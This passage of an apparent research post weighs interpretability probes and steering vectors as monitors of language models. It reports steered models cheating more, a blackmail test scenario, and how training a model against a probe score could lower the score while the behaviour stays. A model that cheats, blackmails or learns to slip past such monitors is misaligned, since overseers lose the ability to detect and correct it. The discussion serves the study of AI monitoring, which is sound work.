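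Those averages are correct, but the rates behind them conflict with the main experiment. There, the first judge found 26% cheating without steering and 44% with it. In the control runs for the subtraction test, the same judge found 80% without steering and 53% with it, so the effect reversed. Each condition had only 30 to 50 responses, and the two judges agreed only moderately. The subtraction test is evidence against a large and consistent effect, but it could have missed a 20-point change in a single condition. The forum's automatic filter also rejected this post under a rule against text written with language models.

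### What a monitor needs

A probe used only to detect a behaviour doesn't have to pass a causal test. It needs only a correlation that holds on the inputs it will receive. A barometer can predict rain even though turning its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them. The operator can still use such a probe to decide when the model should decline to answer or look up a source.

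This reply is right about detection. A causal direction can also be a poor detector. For example, the direction from likely text steered well but did worse than chance on some statements. Causal evidence is necessary to show that the direction is part of how the model produces the behaviour, and for any plan to change the behaviour by steering.

Knowing whether the model uses the direction still has some indirect value for a monitor, because it helps predict when a correlation might fail. In the original two-coordinate model, further training could set the second coordinate to zero without changing any answers, and the probe (0, 1) would stop working. As long as the later layers stayed the same, the first coordinate could not lose its information without changing the answers. This difference could matter if a developer trains a model to lower its probe score, since the score might fall while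 the behaviour stays the same.

Anthropic suggests monitoring vectors such as "desperate" for early warning of misaligned behaviour. Steering with this vector sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed calm, so the activations might reveal a risk that the text does not. But in the blackmail scenario, the vector's score also rose while the model read another person's desperate emails. An operator would still have to measure how often such passages cause false alarms.
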